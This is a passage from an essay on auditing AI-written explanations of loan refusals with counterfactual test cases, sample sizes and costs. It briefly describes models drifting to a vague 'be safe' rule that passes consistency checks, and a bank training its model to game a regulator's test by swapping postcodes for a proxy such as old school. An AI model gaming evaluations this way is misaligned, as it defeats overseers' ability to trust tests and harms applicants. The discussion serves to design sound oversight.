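A vague explanation can also pass. Pres and colleagues found that during consistency training, models often drifted towards "be safe" as their rule for everything, which fits almost any response. A bank's equivalent is "you do not meet our lending criteria". To prevent this, the researchers made the model state what it would refuse, what it would do, and under which conditions. They also found that the test cases need to include both requests the model refuses and requests it fulfils. Qwen3-8B refused so little that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. A test of the bank's twelve-month rule should therefore include applicants with eleven months and applicants with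 thirteen.

A dishonest bank could also train its model for the test. If it knows that the regulator changes postcodes, it can have the model ignore them and use the applicant's old school instead. The regulator can make this harder by choosing the changes after the bank has finalized the model and by varying them from year to year. It won't catch every cheat, but if a bank has adopted its letters and is then found to have rigged the test, the regulator has good reason to penalize it.

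### The cost for routine decisions

Hong and Roth note that writing changed cases by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly have models generate them. On a loan form, editing one field is often enough. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, in which an AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1 to $2. Using a cheaper investigating model cut this to less than a tenth. Even at the higher price, investigating all 200 refusals would cost $200 to $400 before staff time, less than a year's interest on a single $5,000 loan at 10%.

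There is no obvious shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activations helped another AI system predict which changes would matter. None did, although the same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to have hidden quirks.

The bank can test a random sample of letters before sending them, rather than every one. If 9% of a large batch have the postcode fault, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one faulty letter about 99% of the time (1 − 0.91^50). If only 1% have it, the same sample will miss it more often than not. Random samples would therefore find the common faults, and the bank should also test every letter that an applicant disputes.

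### A true explanation of a bad decision

Suppose the applicant's letter meets all five conditions. Her eight months were the actual reason for the refusal, the bank applies the twelve-month rule to everyone, and a director has signed the letter and answers her questions. The rule may still be bad, because people with nine years in a trade and a new employer might repay their loans as reliably as anyone else.

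The five conditions are only conditions for giving an account. This objection is fair if they are treated as a test of good lending, but a forum can still condemn a practice that a bank has honestly reported. The applicant also learns from the letter that she has to challenge the rule.

To judge the rule, a forum would need to know how often such people repay, and the bank may not know, because it has refused them all. It could find out by lending to a random 200 of them. Suppose 8 defaulted, compared with 10 in every 200 of its other customers (both figures are invented). That difference could easily be chance, but the result would give no sign that these people were a worse risk, so the bank would have to justify the rule some other way or drop it.
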